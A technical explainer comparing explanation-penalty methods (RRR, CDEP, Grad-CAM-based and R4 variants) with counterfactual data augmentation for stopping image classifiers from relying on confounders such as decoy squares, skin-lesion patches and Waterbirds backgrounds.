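# Explanation penalties versus counterfactual augmentation: what comparisons on confounded image benchmarks show

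## The problem and the two ways of using a mask

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that learns from labelled example pictures how to label new ones. The labels give the right answer for each picture but don't show which part of the picture makes it right. If an incidental feature tends to appear with a label in the training pictures, such as a hospital's tag on the chest X-rays of pneumonia patients, the network can learn to recognize the tag instead of the disease, and it will then do badly on X-rays from another hospital. Two families of remedies both use a map of the pixels that should not matter in each training picture, but they use it in different ways.

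The simplest case is Decoy MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It is a variant of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with a square of 4 by 4 pixels added in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the brightness of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 0 has a white square (255), every 3 a light grey one (180) and every 7 a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the brightness is random. A small network with two hidden layers classified 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly on plain MNIST, but 99.6% of the training images and only 55% of the test images on Decoy MNIST. One of its errors was reading a 7 as a 3 because of the square.

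Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average prediction loss on the training images. That loss doesn't distinguish correct answers based on the pen strokes from correct answers based on the square. When two features both predict the label, networks tend to rely on the easier one, which is known as simplicity bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), adds that networks also tend to favour the less noisy feature. Here that is the square, whose shade stays at 80 for sevens while the handwriting varies from writer to writer. Training accuracy was higher with the square than without it, presumably because the square helped the network classify badly written digits.

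Still, the network did not rely entirely on the square. If it had, it would have scored about 10% on the test images. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, attributes the remaining accuracy partly to the decoy rule not being simple (ten shades, any of four corners) and the digits not being very hard. In a separate toy dataset with two usable rules, Ross found a wide range of settings in which the network learned a blend of both, so networks can rely on such a feature to different degrees.

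The drop to 55% is visible only because Ross and colleagues built a test set with random shades. If they had followed the usual practice of setting aside a random part of the collected images for testing, the sevens in the test set would have had dark grey squares too, and the score would have stayed high. Anyone comparing the two networks on such data would have preferred the one that had learned the square. The problem is general. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that validation and test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, so accuracy stays high throughout development and falls when the network is used on data from somewhere else.

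### The terms, on one digit

A *confounder* is an image feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The grey square is one, since repainting it does not turn a 7 into a 3. Statisticians use the word more strictly, for a common cause of two variables. Papers on image classifiers also use the terms spurious correlation, shortcut and Clever Hans effect, the last named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' faces. Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a property of the data and say that a shortcut exists only once a model relies on it.

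A *mask* is a second image of the same size that marks pixels that are irrelevant to the label. For the decoy 7, it has a 1 at each of the 16 pixels of the square and a 0 at the other 768. Each image needs its own mask because the square is in different corners in different images. A 0 means only that the pixel is unmarked. The blank margin around the digit has 0s even though it is as irrelevant as the square. Some authors mark the relevant pixels instead, which for the 7 would be its strokes.

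In these methods, an *explanation* scores each pixel of an image by how much it affected the network's answer for that image. The simplest score is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. For the misread 7, high scores in the corner show that the square caused the error.

An *explanation penalty* makes those scores part of training. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) write the general form of the loss as the prediction error plus a number λ times an explanation error. For the decoy 7, the explanation error grows with the scores on the 16 masked pixels, so a network that gets the digit right by using the square still has a high loss, unlike one that uses the strokes. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. If λ is far too large, the prediction error has little effect on training, and Ross found that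 the network then does no better than guessing.

*Counterfactual augmentation* adds edited images to the training set. One kind of edit changes the shade of the square on the 7 and keeps the label 7. Another erases the strokes, leaves the square, and labels the result "not 7". Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) tried both in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. They call an image "counterfactual" only if the object has been removed, and "factual" if the background has changed but the label has not. Other papers use the term "counterexamples". The broad sense of "counterfactual", which covers both kinds of edit, is more convenient for comparing augmentation with penalties.

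*Unconfounded test data* are test images in which the confounder no longer goes with the label, like the digits with random shades. Designs differ in how far they break the link. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) gave every test digit the decoy of some other digit, so a network that relied on the decoy alone would score zero, against roughly one in ten with random shades. Scores from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) stress that accuracy on unconfounded test data is only a stand-in for what one wants to know. It can show that a network has stopped using the confounder that the experimenters knew about, but not whether it uses others.

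*Worst-group accuracy* is the last of the terms. One sorts the test images into groups by label and confounder, measures accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest figure. Sevens with the square of a 7 would be one group, and sevens with the square of a 3 another. Suppose a network gets 99% of the first kind right and 40% of the second, and the second kind makes up a twentieth of the test images. The average is then about 96%, and it looks fine. (Ten digits and ten shades make a hundred groups. Heo and colleagues group their decoy digits by label alone, which makes ten, so "worst group" need not mean the same thing in two papers on the same benchmark.)

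The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be very large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which 95% of the birds stood against the matching background. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The average stayed high largely because only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by the training proportions, so a network that got every such bird wrong would lose little more than one point. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since the fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including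 those 56. It had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. Reporting both average and worst-group accuracy is still standard, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does so on the same dataset.

### One mask, two uses

The two methods use the mask at different points. In the decoy 7, the mask marks 16 pixels. An explanation penalty uses the mask in the loss, so the images stay the same and training lowers the explanation scores on those pixels. Counterfactual augmentation uses no explanations. It uses the mask to edit images, and training includes additional sevens whose squares have other shades. Chang and colleagues describe the first method as breaking the link between confounder and label via the model, and the second as breaking it via the data.

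Ross and colleagues preferred the penalty because it doesn't require the experimenter to choose what replaces the masked pixels. Random grey works for a square on a digit, but it is less obvious what should replace a forest. They also liked that the penalty is soft, because human masks are imprecise and deleting everything under a mask relies too much on its accuracy.

Heo and colleagues object that an explanation is local, meaning that it describes how the network responds to small changes around one training image. A response that is flat near shade 80 may be quite different at shade 180. They argue that the network has to be very smooth for the penalty to work over the whole range, and that smoothness reduces accuracy. Edited images cover the larger change directly because they contain the other shades. But augmentation covers only the changes that someone has generated, and the number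 of possible changes grows very fast with the number of masked pixels. Heo and colleagues concede this limitation, which suggests that the size of the confounder should affect the outcome. Only experiments can show which effect is larger on real images.

### Three families of benchmark

A confounded benchmark is a dataset with a known confounder that the experimenters can mask, and a way to test without that confounder. Three families of these benchmarks are central to the comparison.

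Decoy digits are MNIST images with a patch that encodes the label. Some versions instead use Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Recent papers still use these benchmarks. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tests on Decoy MNIST, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses Fashion-MNIST with a patch, a background or a colour cast as the confounder.

The skin-lesion images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. The version that Rieger and colleagues prepared has 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do.

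Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.

| | Decoy digits | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Grey square | Coloured patch | Whole background |
| Size | 2% of the pixels in the original; up to half the image in variants | A region beside the lesion | Everything except the bird |
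| Added by the experimenters? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clean test set? | Yes | Only in part | Yes |

The decoy's size varies even within a family. The original square covers 16 of 784 pixels. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each of the four corners, for a total of 64 pixels, and Heo and colleagues let the decoy fill half of the picture. Two papers can therefore both report results on "decoy MNIST" for very different tasks.

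It also matters whether the experimenters added the confounder themselves. If they add a square to each image, they know exactly where it is and can be fairly sure that they have added nothing else. The patches in the skin images were there from the start, so Rieger and colleagues had to find them with software that split each image into segments and picked out those whose average colour was far from a typical light skin tone. In a later ISIC collection, Friedrich and colleagues noticed dark corners that looked like a second confounder, which no mask covered. A method can therefore stop a model from relying on the patches in that collection and still show no gain in accuracy.

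The skin images allow only a partial clean test, because the collection contains no malignant lesion with a patch next to it. The usual solution is to drop the images with patches from the test set, which catches a network that takes the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. But researchers cannot use these data to measure how often a network would call a malignant lesion benign because of a patch, which would be the worse mistake for a patient. Waterbirds does not have this gap, because Sagawa and colleagues generated the pictures and could place each kind of bird equally often on water and on land in the validation and test sets.

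The benchmarks also differ in how well the confounder predicts the label. The shade of the square determines the digit, and the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. A patch is more informative when present than when absent. Every lesion with a patch is benign, but on Rieger and colleagues' counts, the absence of one raises the chance of malignancy only from about 11% to about 19%.

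Someone who has masks and must choose a method needs to know whether an explanation penalty or counterfactual augmentation gives higher accuracy on unconfounded test data. They need to know whether the answer holds for confounders ranging from a small square to an entire background, and how it changes as the confounder predicts the label more or less strongly. They can use the same mask in both the loss and the image editor, so they also need to know whether combining the methods is better than using either alone.

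## Writing the penalty: gradients, relevance scores and activation maps

All explanation penalties add λ times an explanation loss to the prediction loss, but they differ in how they compute the explanation loss. The choice matters because if the explanation loss can be small while the network still uses the confounder, training can produce a network that relies on the confounder but whose explanations don't show this.

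### The squared input gradient

The penalty of Ross and colleagues usually goes by RRR, after the title of their 2017 paper. Later papers also call it Grad-Reg or R3. For one image, let m_d be 1 at masked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let p_k be the probability that the network gives to class k. The explanation loss is

R = Σ_d ( m_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )²

The penalty measures how fast the sum of the logarithms of the class probabilities changes as each pixel d gets brighter. It sets this rate to zero for unmasked pixels, then squares the rates and adds them up. For the decoy 7, only 16 of the 784 terms can be non-zero. An image without a mask adds nothing, so the method runs even if only some images have masks. The full loss also has a third term, weight decay, which is a constant times the sum of the squared network weights. This routine part of training keeps the weights small, and it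 becomes important below.

Ross and colleagues could instead have rewarded large gradients on the relevant pixels. They decided against it because those gradients should often be small too when an input is far from the boundary between two classes, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

They differentiated the sum over all classes because it gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the boundary. They did not try the gradient for one specific class, which is what several later papers use. The two versions behave differently, and a little algebra shows how. A network first computes a raw score z_k for each class, the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes, the derivative in RRR works out as

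∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k = Σ_k (1 − K·p_k) · ∂z_k/∂x_d

If the network gives every class the same probability, p_k = 1/K, then every bracket is zero and so is the penalty on that image, however strongly the logits depend on the grey square. The penalty grows as the network's predictions become more confident.

The single-class version comes from Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, who wanted to stop networks from overfitting small sets of medical scans. They penalised the gradient of the output for "unhealthy" at all pixels outside the lesion. Chang and colleagues adapted this to many classes by using the logit of the true class, z_y, and called the result Sal:

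R = Σ_d m_d · (∂z_y/∂x_d)² / Σ_d m_d

The division turns the sum into an average, so a large mask does not automatically bring a large penalty. This formula has no bracket, so images the model is undecided about count in full. But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and this formula contains just one logit. On an image of a 7, the shade of the square could lower the logits of the other nine digits without affecting the logit for 7, and the penalty would be zero. Conversely, a change that raises all ten logits equally is penalized even though it alters no prediction. Simpson and colleagues defined a second version that avoids both problems by differentiating the gap between the two logits, |z_1 − z_0|, but only for two classes.

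Chang and colleagues chose the true-class logit because the original RRR form did not perform well for them, and they cite *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) as finding the same. That paper gives only limited support for the choice. In one of its experiments, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, while a small box in one of the bottom corners revealed the answer. Both RRR and the GradMask version that uses the gap between logits stopped the network from following the box, but they trained unstably and never reached the best performance. The network did learn the task with two other methods, which made its internal activations on the full image match those on a copy with the irrelevant pixels shuffled. The problem in that experiment seems to be gradient penalties in general, at least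 as tuned there, rather than the sum over classes. A comparison that reports a weak "RRR" baseline should still specify which output it differentiated.

### Contributions instead of slopes

Rieger and colleagues penalise how much the square, as it is, adds to the answer, rather than how the answer would change if the square got slightly brighter. Their method, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition, an explanation technique that splits the signal inside the network into a part β from the masked pixels and a part γ from everything else.

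At the input, β is the image with every pixel outside the masked region set to zero, and γ is the image with every pixel inside it set to zero, so they add up to the original. Each layer then passes on both parts. A layer that only multiplies by weights can process them separately, since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. Splitting the bias (the constant that a layer adds) and the non-linear steps requires a convention, which Rieger and colleagues take from Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018). The two parts share the bias in proportion to their sizes. At a ReLU, a common non-linear step that replaces negative values with zero, the new β is ReLU(β), and the new γ is the unit's actual output minus ReLU(β). At the last layer, β and γ add up to the logits, and β is the score of the masked region.

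Suppose one unit receives +2 from the square and −3 from the pen strokes. The total is −1, so the unit outputs 0, and its gradient is also 0. Contextual decomposition assigns +2 to the square and −2 to the strokes. It therefore captures the square's influence, which the strokes cancel in this image but which could show up in another image with fainter strokes.

To compute the explanation loss in CDEP, Rieger and colleagues put these scores on the scale of probabilities, then sum the absolute differences between them and target values that the user supplies. The target for a confounder is zero. Because the network computes β in the forward pass, training needs only first derivatives, whereas RRR needs second derivatives.

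CDEP can also handle some confounders that no mask can isolate. In one test by Rieger and colleagues, each digit had its own colour, so the confounder and the strokes occupied the same pixels. The penalty applied to the contribution of each pixel on its own. A single pixel can carry colour but not shape, so the network could still use groups of pixels to recognise shape.

The score depends on what brightness a pixel value of zero represents. If every masked pixel is zero, β starts at zero and stays there through all the layers, so a network could use a pure black patch as a cue without any penalty. The decoy squares avoid this problem, at least if black is still zero after preprocessing, because the darkest square has a brightness of 30.

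### Activation maps and their coarse grid

The third kind of score comes from late in the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each layer produces a stack of maps, or channels, that show where its filters responded. Later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns but keep only a coarse record of where they are. Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method, turns the last convolutional layer into a heatmap. For a chosen class k, it averages the gradient of the class's output over all positions in each channel H_c, which gives one weight w_c per channel. It then combines the channels:

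heatmap = ReLU( Σ_c w_c · H_c )

Software then stretches the small heatmap to the size of the image by interpolation.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) moved the RRR penalty to this layer in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, and their version is called RRR-G. Their printed formula is nearly the RRR formula with the activations of the last convolutional layer in place of the pixels, plus weights for unbalanced classes. It therefore penalises the gradients from which Grad-CAM builds its map, not the finished map. Friedrich and colleagues list Grad-CAM itself as the explanation that RRR-G uses, but penalising the gradients is not equivalent to penalising the map. The map discards negative values, so a region that counts against the chosen class looks irrelevant there, but it still counts in the squared gradient.

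Either way, the mask and the grid have to match in size, and matching them loses precision. For example, a small digit network with a 5 by 5 filter layer, a step that halves the resolution, and another 5 by 5 filter layer reduces a 28 by 28 image to an 8 by 8 grid. When the grid is stretched back over the image, each cell covers 3.5 by 3.5 pixels, so the decoy square in the corner lies almost entirely under one cell. But each cell receives input from 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. Four cells receive input from the square, and a penalty on the corner cell barely affects the other three, which can still transmit the square's shade. The corner cell also receives input from some of the pen strokes, so the penalty suppresses useful evidence too.

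This matters less for large confounders. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to classify images of sugar-beet leaf discs as healthy or diseased, and it learned to use the nutrient gel around the leaf. Their mask covered the entire background, so an error of one cell at the edge of the leaf is relatively small.

### Influence functions and rewards

Shao and colleagues proposed Right for Better Reasons (RBR) in 2021. The method, which also appears in published comparisons, keeps the penalty but replaces the input gradient with an influence function, an estimate of how a small change to the training data would alter the trained model. Heo and colleagues left RBR out of their comparison because its code was not public and it was hard to rebuild.

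In HINT (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2019), the user marks the relevant region rather than the irrelevant one, and the loss grows when the network's ranking of regions by importance disagrees with the human one. Using ranks avoids one of Ross and colleagues' objections to rewards, because nobody has to specify how large a gradient should be. But as Friedrich and colleagues point out, rewarding the right region does not guarantee that the network ignores the wrong one, and people often find it easier to say what is irrelevant than what is relevant. For example, a pathologist can be sure that the gel is irrelevant without knowing where on the leaf an early infection shows.

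### A learned direction in place of a mask

All of these methods need someone to mark pixels, which is impossible when the confounder has no location, as when one scanner produces slightly brighter images than another. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called RR-ClArC that needs only a yes-or-no label on each image for whether the confounder is present.

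The method starts from a trained network and picks one layer, usually a late one. Each image produces a list of activations a there, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The images with the confounder lie, on average, in a certain direction from those without it. Dreyer and colleagues estimate this direction as

h = Σ (a − mean of a) · (t − mean of t)

where t is 1 for images with the confounder and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over the labelled images. They then fine-tune the later layers with the explanation loss

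R = ( ∇_a f · h )²

The penalty is the squared rate at which the output f changes as the activations move along h. The method freezes the chosen layer and all the layers before it, because otherwise training could shift the representation and h would no longer point at the confounder. The penalty can also apply to a single class. If a collar is a misleading cue for hair colour but a useful one for another label, the network can unlearn it for hair colour only.

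The result depends on how accurate the direction is. A common way to find one is to train a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, to separate the two groups of activations and use its weights. But the direction that best separates the groups need not be the one that leads from one to the other. Dreyer and colleagues tested this by adding the artefact to clean images and measuring how the activations moved. In one standard network, the overall cosine similarity with the measured direction was above 0.9 for their formula and below 0.6 for the classifiers.

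When only one class has the confounder, as with the skin patches, every malignant lesion is in the group without patches. If all images with patches are compared to all images without them, the direction will partly reflect the difference between benign and malignant, which the network should keep. Comparing benign images with patches to benign images without them avoids this.

Dreyer and colleagues also ran RRR on confounders with no specific location in the image, including a uniform brightening of hand X-rays. Afterwards, the heatmaps tended to highlight arbitrary features, which is unsurprising because a mask for such a confounder has to cover the whole image.

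### A shortcut with no penalty

RRR, Sal and RR-ClArC all use derivatives at the training images, and this leaves a gap. Suppose a network has to tell sevens from threes, and the decoy is a single masked pixel with brightness s. As in the decoy digits, s is 80 for every 7 and 180 for every 3. Let z be the logit for "3" minus the logit for "7", and suppose that the network ignores the pen strokes and computes

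z = −5 + ½·ReLU(s − 120) − ½·ReLU(s − 140)

Up to a brightness of 120, z is −5. It then climbs to +5 at 140 and stays there. On the training images the network is right every time, with a confidence of 99.3%. The slope of z is zero at 80 and zero at 180, so the gradient penalty is exactly zero for any λ. Yet the network relies on nothing but the decoy, and it will call a 7 with a brightness of 180 a 3. Two ReLU units are enough to build it. (CDEP would not miss this case, since the masked pixel clearly contributes to the output at 180.)

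A flat slope at the training images limits the decoy's effect across the whole range of shades only if the function is smooth. Suppose the slope can change by at most c for each unit of brightness. If z is flat at 80 and at 180, it rises most by steepening until 130 and then levelling off, for a total of c × 100² / 4, or 2,500c. A rise of 10 therefore needs c to be at least 0.004. With a limit a tenth of that size, the decoy could move z by no more than 1. The maximum rise grows with the square of the distance between the shades, so c must shrink by the same factor to keep the decoy's effect equally small.

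Heo and colleagues proved a version of this in 2023, as their Theorem 1. They consider a regression with two inputs, where x_1 is relevant and x_2 is the shortcut, and they fit it with a Gaussian process, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with data. Each input has a length scale θ, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. A gamma distribution with parameters α and β governs 1/θ² for both inputs, with a mean of α/β, so a small α/β means long length scales and smooth functions. To imitate a perfectly successful gradient penalty, they require ∂f/∂x_2 = 0 at every training point. They then show that moving the shortcut by δ still changes the output:

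f(x_1, x_2 + δ) − f(x_1, x_2) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x_1²x_2⁶ + δx_1²x_2⁵)

The symbol Θ means "of this order of magnitude". The lower bound shrinks only if the factor α/β in front does, which means allowing only very smooth functions.

Heo and colleagues agree that making the function smooth in x_2 alone would solve the problem in their regression, but ordinary neural networks have no separate smoothness setting for each input. Weight decay, the usual tool, smooths the response to the pen strokes as well as to the square.

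The theorem is about two-input Gaussian processes, not image classifiers, and its proof relies on differentiation being a linear operation. Heo and colleagues suggest that it may extend to other explanation methods that are also linear. The theorem does not directly cover CDEP, which does not treat ReLUs linearly. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network with RRR on a toy problem with two inputs. Without weight decay, the class boundary ran parallel to the shortcut's axis at every training point, as the penalty requires, but curved between those points. With strong weight decay, the boundary became straight.

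Heo and colleagues measured the gradients of a network trained with RRR on their decoy digits, where half of each image is decoy. The median gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half. A network trained on worst-case changes to the decoy, a form of augmentation, had a much larger gradient on the decoy (6.7), but this was only a twentieth of its gradient on the digit. RRR had apparently made the network less sensitive to the digit as well as the decoy. Heo and colleagues explain that the penalty can itself smooth the network, because shrinking all gradients is one way to shrink the masked ones.

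*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also supports this. It varied both the weight decay and the share of training images with masks on Decoy MNIST. The accuracy of RRR and other earlier methods fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its tuned value but hardly changed with the share of images with masks. On that benchmark, at least, much of the penalty's apparent benefit may have come from the smoothing. A fair comparison therefore has to tune weight decay for the uncorrected network too.

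### Penalising a whole neighbourhood

The same paper proposes a repair, R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". R4 does not penalise the masked gradient at the training image alone. It penalises the largest masked gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the image, where only the masked pixels may vary:

R = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m · ∇f(x + m·ξ) ‖

Here ξ is a change to the pixels, ε is its maximum size, and m multiplies pixel by pixel. In the example with the sevens and threes, the slope on the ramp between 120 and 140 is ½. With ε at 40 or less, the neighbourhoods of the two training shades don't reach the ramp and the penalty is still zero, but with a larger ε it is positive. Once ε is 50, the neighbourhoods cover the whole range from 80 to 180, and z cannot change by more than 100 times the largest slope. This supplies the smoothness that Heo and colleagues found missing,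 but only in the masked pixels, so the response to the pen strokes can stay sharp. The user has to choose an ε that covers the range over which the confounder varies.

The paper gives a general bound of this kind. If the masked gradient stays below D throughout the neighbourhood, the output changes by at most D·ε·(1 + ε/2). The proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes, which is not true in general because a small ripple can have gentle slopes and very sharp bends. The bound still holds, since a function with a slope below D cannot change by more than D·ε over a distance of ε.

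Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for a realistic network, so the paper offers three approximations.

- Rand-R4 draws random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst one. It is simple and works with large networks, but it can miss a steep region that takes up little of the neighbourhood.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst change step by step. At each step it moves the masked pixels in the direction that most increases the gradient's departure from its original value, and then returns to the allowed neighbourhood if it has left it. Like random sampling, it can only underestimate the maximum.
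- Cert-R4 computes an upper limit. It replaces each masked pixel with an interval, from x − ε to x + ε, and uses interval arithmetic to carry these ranges forward through the network and then back through the gradient calculation. The result is a range for each pixel's gradient that is certain to contain every value it can take in the neighbourhood. These ranges are always too wide, and they widen quickly in large networks.

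The search in Adv-R4 can also stall. In the example, the slope stays at zero around a brightness of 80, so no small step increases it and a search that starts there does not move. A random starting point would help.

R4's formulas are also worth checking before implementation. The objective above contains the masked gradient itself, but the formulas printed for the three approximations measure how far the gradient in the neighbourhood differs from the gradient at the original image. Suppose that z rose in a straight line from −5 at a brightness of 80 to +5 at 180. The slope would be 0.1 everywhere, so the objective would penalise it, but the difference between any two slopes would be zero, so the printed formulas used alone would not. Adding the ordinary RRR term fixes this because it penalises the slope at the original image.

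## Making the edited images: random fill, inpainting and worst-case changes

Counterfactual augmentation needs no explanation score, but it does require choosing what replaces the confounder. The simplest option is to fill the region with random numbers, which takes one line of code, and the most elaborate is to have a generative model redraw the image. An edited image is useful only if it weakens the link between the confounder and the label, and some plausible edits barely weaken it.

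### Copies with a changed region

The simplest way to make the edited images comes from CAIPI, an interactive training method that Teso and Kersting proposed in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) and published as *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). The program picks an image, predicts its label, and shows the user the prediction with an explanation from LIME, a tool that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. For each marked part, CAIPI then adds c copies of the image to the training set, with that part changed and the label kept. If the label is wrong, the user corrects only the label.

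Schramowski and colleagues call these copies counterexamples, or CE. No user is needed to make them if masks already exist. In a test on clothing images with decoy squares, Teso and Kersting made one, three or five copies of every training image and randomised the square's pixels in each copy.

Teso and Kersting explain why copies work with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Two copies of a 7 that differ only in the shade of the square have the same score if both lie exactly on the margin, the minimum distance that the classifier must keep from the class boundary. The difference in shade therefore adds nothing to the score, so the weight on shade is zero. Copies well beyond the margin have no effect on the classifier. Teso and Kersting suggest that it may be more efficient to generate only the copies that influence the current model. The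 more elaborate methods below build on this idea.

The recipe doesn't need gradients, so it works with any type of classifier that can express the rule that the copies support. Teso and Kersting tested this on tiny coloured images in which two rules always gave the same answer, with copies that contradicted one of the rules. The copies had little effect on a support vector machine whose penalty tends to spread weight over many features, but a clear effect on one whose penalty favours a few features. Slany (2025) generalises the algorithm in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*.

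CAIPI allows three kinds of change to a marked part: random values, some alternative value, or the values of the same part in another training image of the same class. The last would be useless on decoy digits because, for example, every 7 in the training set has a square of shade 80, so copying the square from another 7 changes nothing.

### How much of the link survives

Random values work better, but they don't remove the link as long as the originals stay in the training set. A small calculation illustrates this. Assume ten classes and a confounder that matches the label in every original image. Each original gets c copies, and the confounder in each copy is drawn at random from the ten possible values, so it matches the label by chance one time in ten. The share of training images in which the confounder matches the label is then

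(1 + c/10) / (1 + c)

This share is 55% for one copy, 32.5% for three and 25% for five, and it approaches the chance level of 10% only when c is very large. With one copy, an image with the square of a 7 is still 11 times as likely to be a 7 as a 3. With five copies, it is three times as likely. This hardly matters for a clearly written digit, but for a badly written one the square is still useful evidence, and a network can lower its training loss by using it. Leaving out the originals, or drawing a new random shade every time an image comes up in training, brings the share down to 10% immediately.

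The calculation assumes that the copies differ from the originals only in the square's shade. But if each of the 16 pixels gets its own random value, the square becomes speckled, with an average brightness usually within about 20 of 128. A network could then learn to use the shade of plain squares and ignore speckled ones. It would fit all the training images and keep the shortcut. Training may not produce such a network, and Teso and Kersting's copies did raise test accuracy considerably, but a low training loss does not rule it out.

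A constant fill has a similar weakness. Suppose every copy gets a square of shade 128, which is almost the shade of a 5 (130). The network learns that this shade indicates nothing about the digit. But a shade of 80 still occurs only on 7s, so the network can still use it to identify them. The most useful copies pair a digit with a confounder value that normally belongs to another digit, such as a 7 with the square of a 3.

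### Keeping the object or removing it

For photographs, Chang and colleagues edit either side of the mask. Let r be a mask with a 1 at each relevant pixel (the reverse of the decoy masks), and let x̂ be the new pixel values. Multiplying pixel by pixel, the two kinds of edited image are

factual image = r·x + (1 − r)·x̂

counterfactual image = (1 − r)·x + r·x̂

The factual image keeps its label. For the counterfactual image, such as a forest without its bird, the correct label is only "not a bird", which the usual loss cannot handle because it needs a single right class. Chang and colleagues therefore use

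−log(1 − P(y))

where P(y) is the probability that the network gives to the original class. If the network is still 95% sure that it sees a bird in the empty forest, the loss is about 3.0. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 0.11. The total loss is the sum of this term and the ordinary losses on the original and factual images, all with equal weight.

They also tried two other losses for the counterfactual images. The first trained the network to give all classes equal probability, because an empty forest belongs to none of them, but this did little to remove the reliance on backgrounds. The second trained it to give equal probability to every class except the original one. This worked better, but not as well as the loss above, which doesn't constrain how the remaining probability is divided.

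Waterbirds has only two classes, so "not a waterbird" means "landbird", and the loss trains the network to call an empty lake a landbird. Each background then appears once with its original label and once with the opposite label, so the background alone cannot predict the label. A single factual copy achieves less because, by the same reasoning as for the digits, one copy with a random background in a two-class problem leaves a perfect confounder matching the label 75% of the time. However, a network could fit the counterfactual images by checking whether the picture contains any bird and then going by the background. Factual images count against that rule because they show the same bird against a different background.

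The fills that Chang and colleagues compared differ in how much work they take and in how natural the result looks.

| Fill | New pixel values | Region it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Mid-grey everywhere | Object |
| Random | Coarse random values plus fine noise | Object or background |
| Shuffle | The region's own pixels in random order | Object or background |
| Tile | The largest rectangle of background without the object, repeated | Object |
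| CAGAN | Inpainting by a generative network | Object |
| Mixed-Rand | Tiled background from an image of another class | Background |
| FGSM | The old background plus one step in the direction that increases the loss | Background |

CAGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Chang and colleagues used a version that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to fill holes in images to match their surroundings.

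Some of these fills leave the confounder readable. Shuffling keeps every pixel value and changes only the order, so a plain grey square looks the same afterwards and a shuffled lake is still blue on average. Shuffling does destroy texture and layout, which may be enough for many photographs, and Chang and colleagues recommend Shuffle or Random for factual images based on their 2021 experiments. Mixed-Rand breaks the link between object and background more directly, by placing an object in front of backgrounds that normally go with other classes. Chang and colleagues left Mixed-Rand out of one comparison, on nine broad ImageNet classes, because two of the test sets mix objects and backgrounds in the same way, which would have given it an unfair advantage.

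The shape of the hole matters too. If a bird is cut out along its outline and the hole is filled with grey, anyone can still recognise the bird from its silhouette, but the training label is "not a bird". The network would then learn to ignore the shape of a bird, which is the opposite of what the edit is for. Chang and colleagues therefore removed the whole rectangle around the object when making counterfactual images for the nine-class set. For factual images they used the exact outline, because the shape matches the label.

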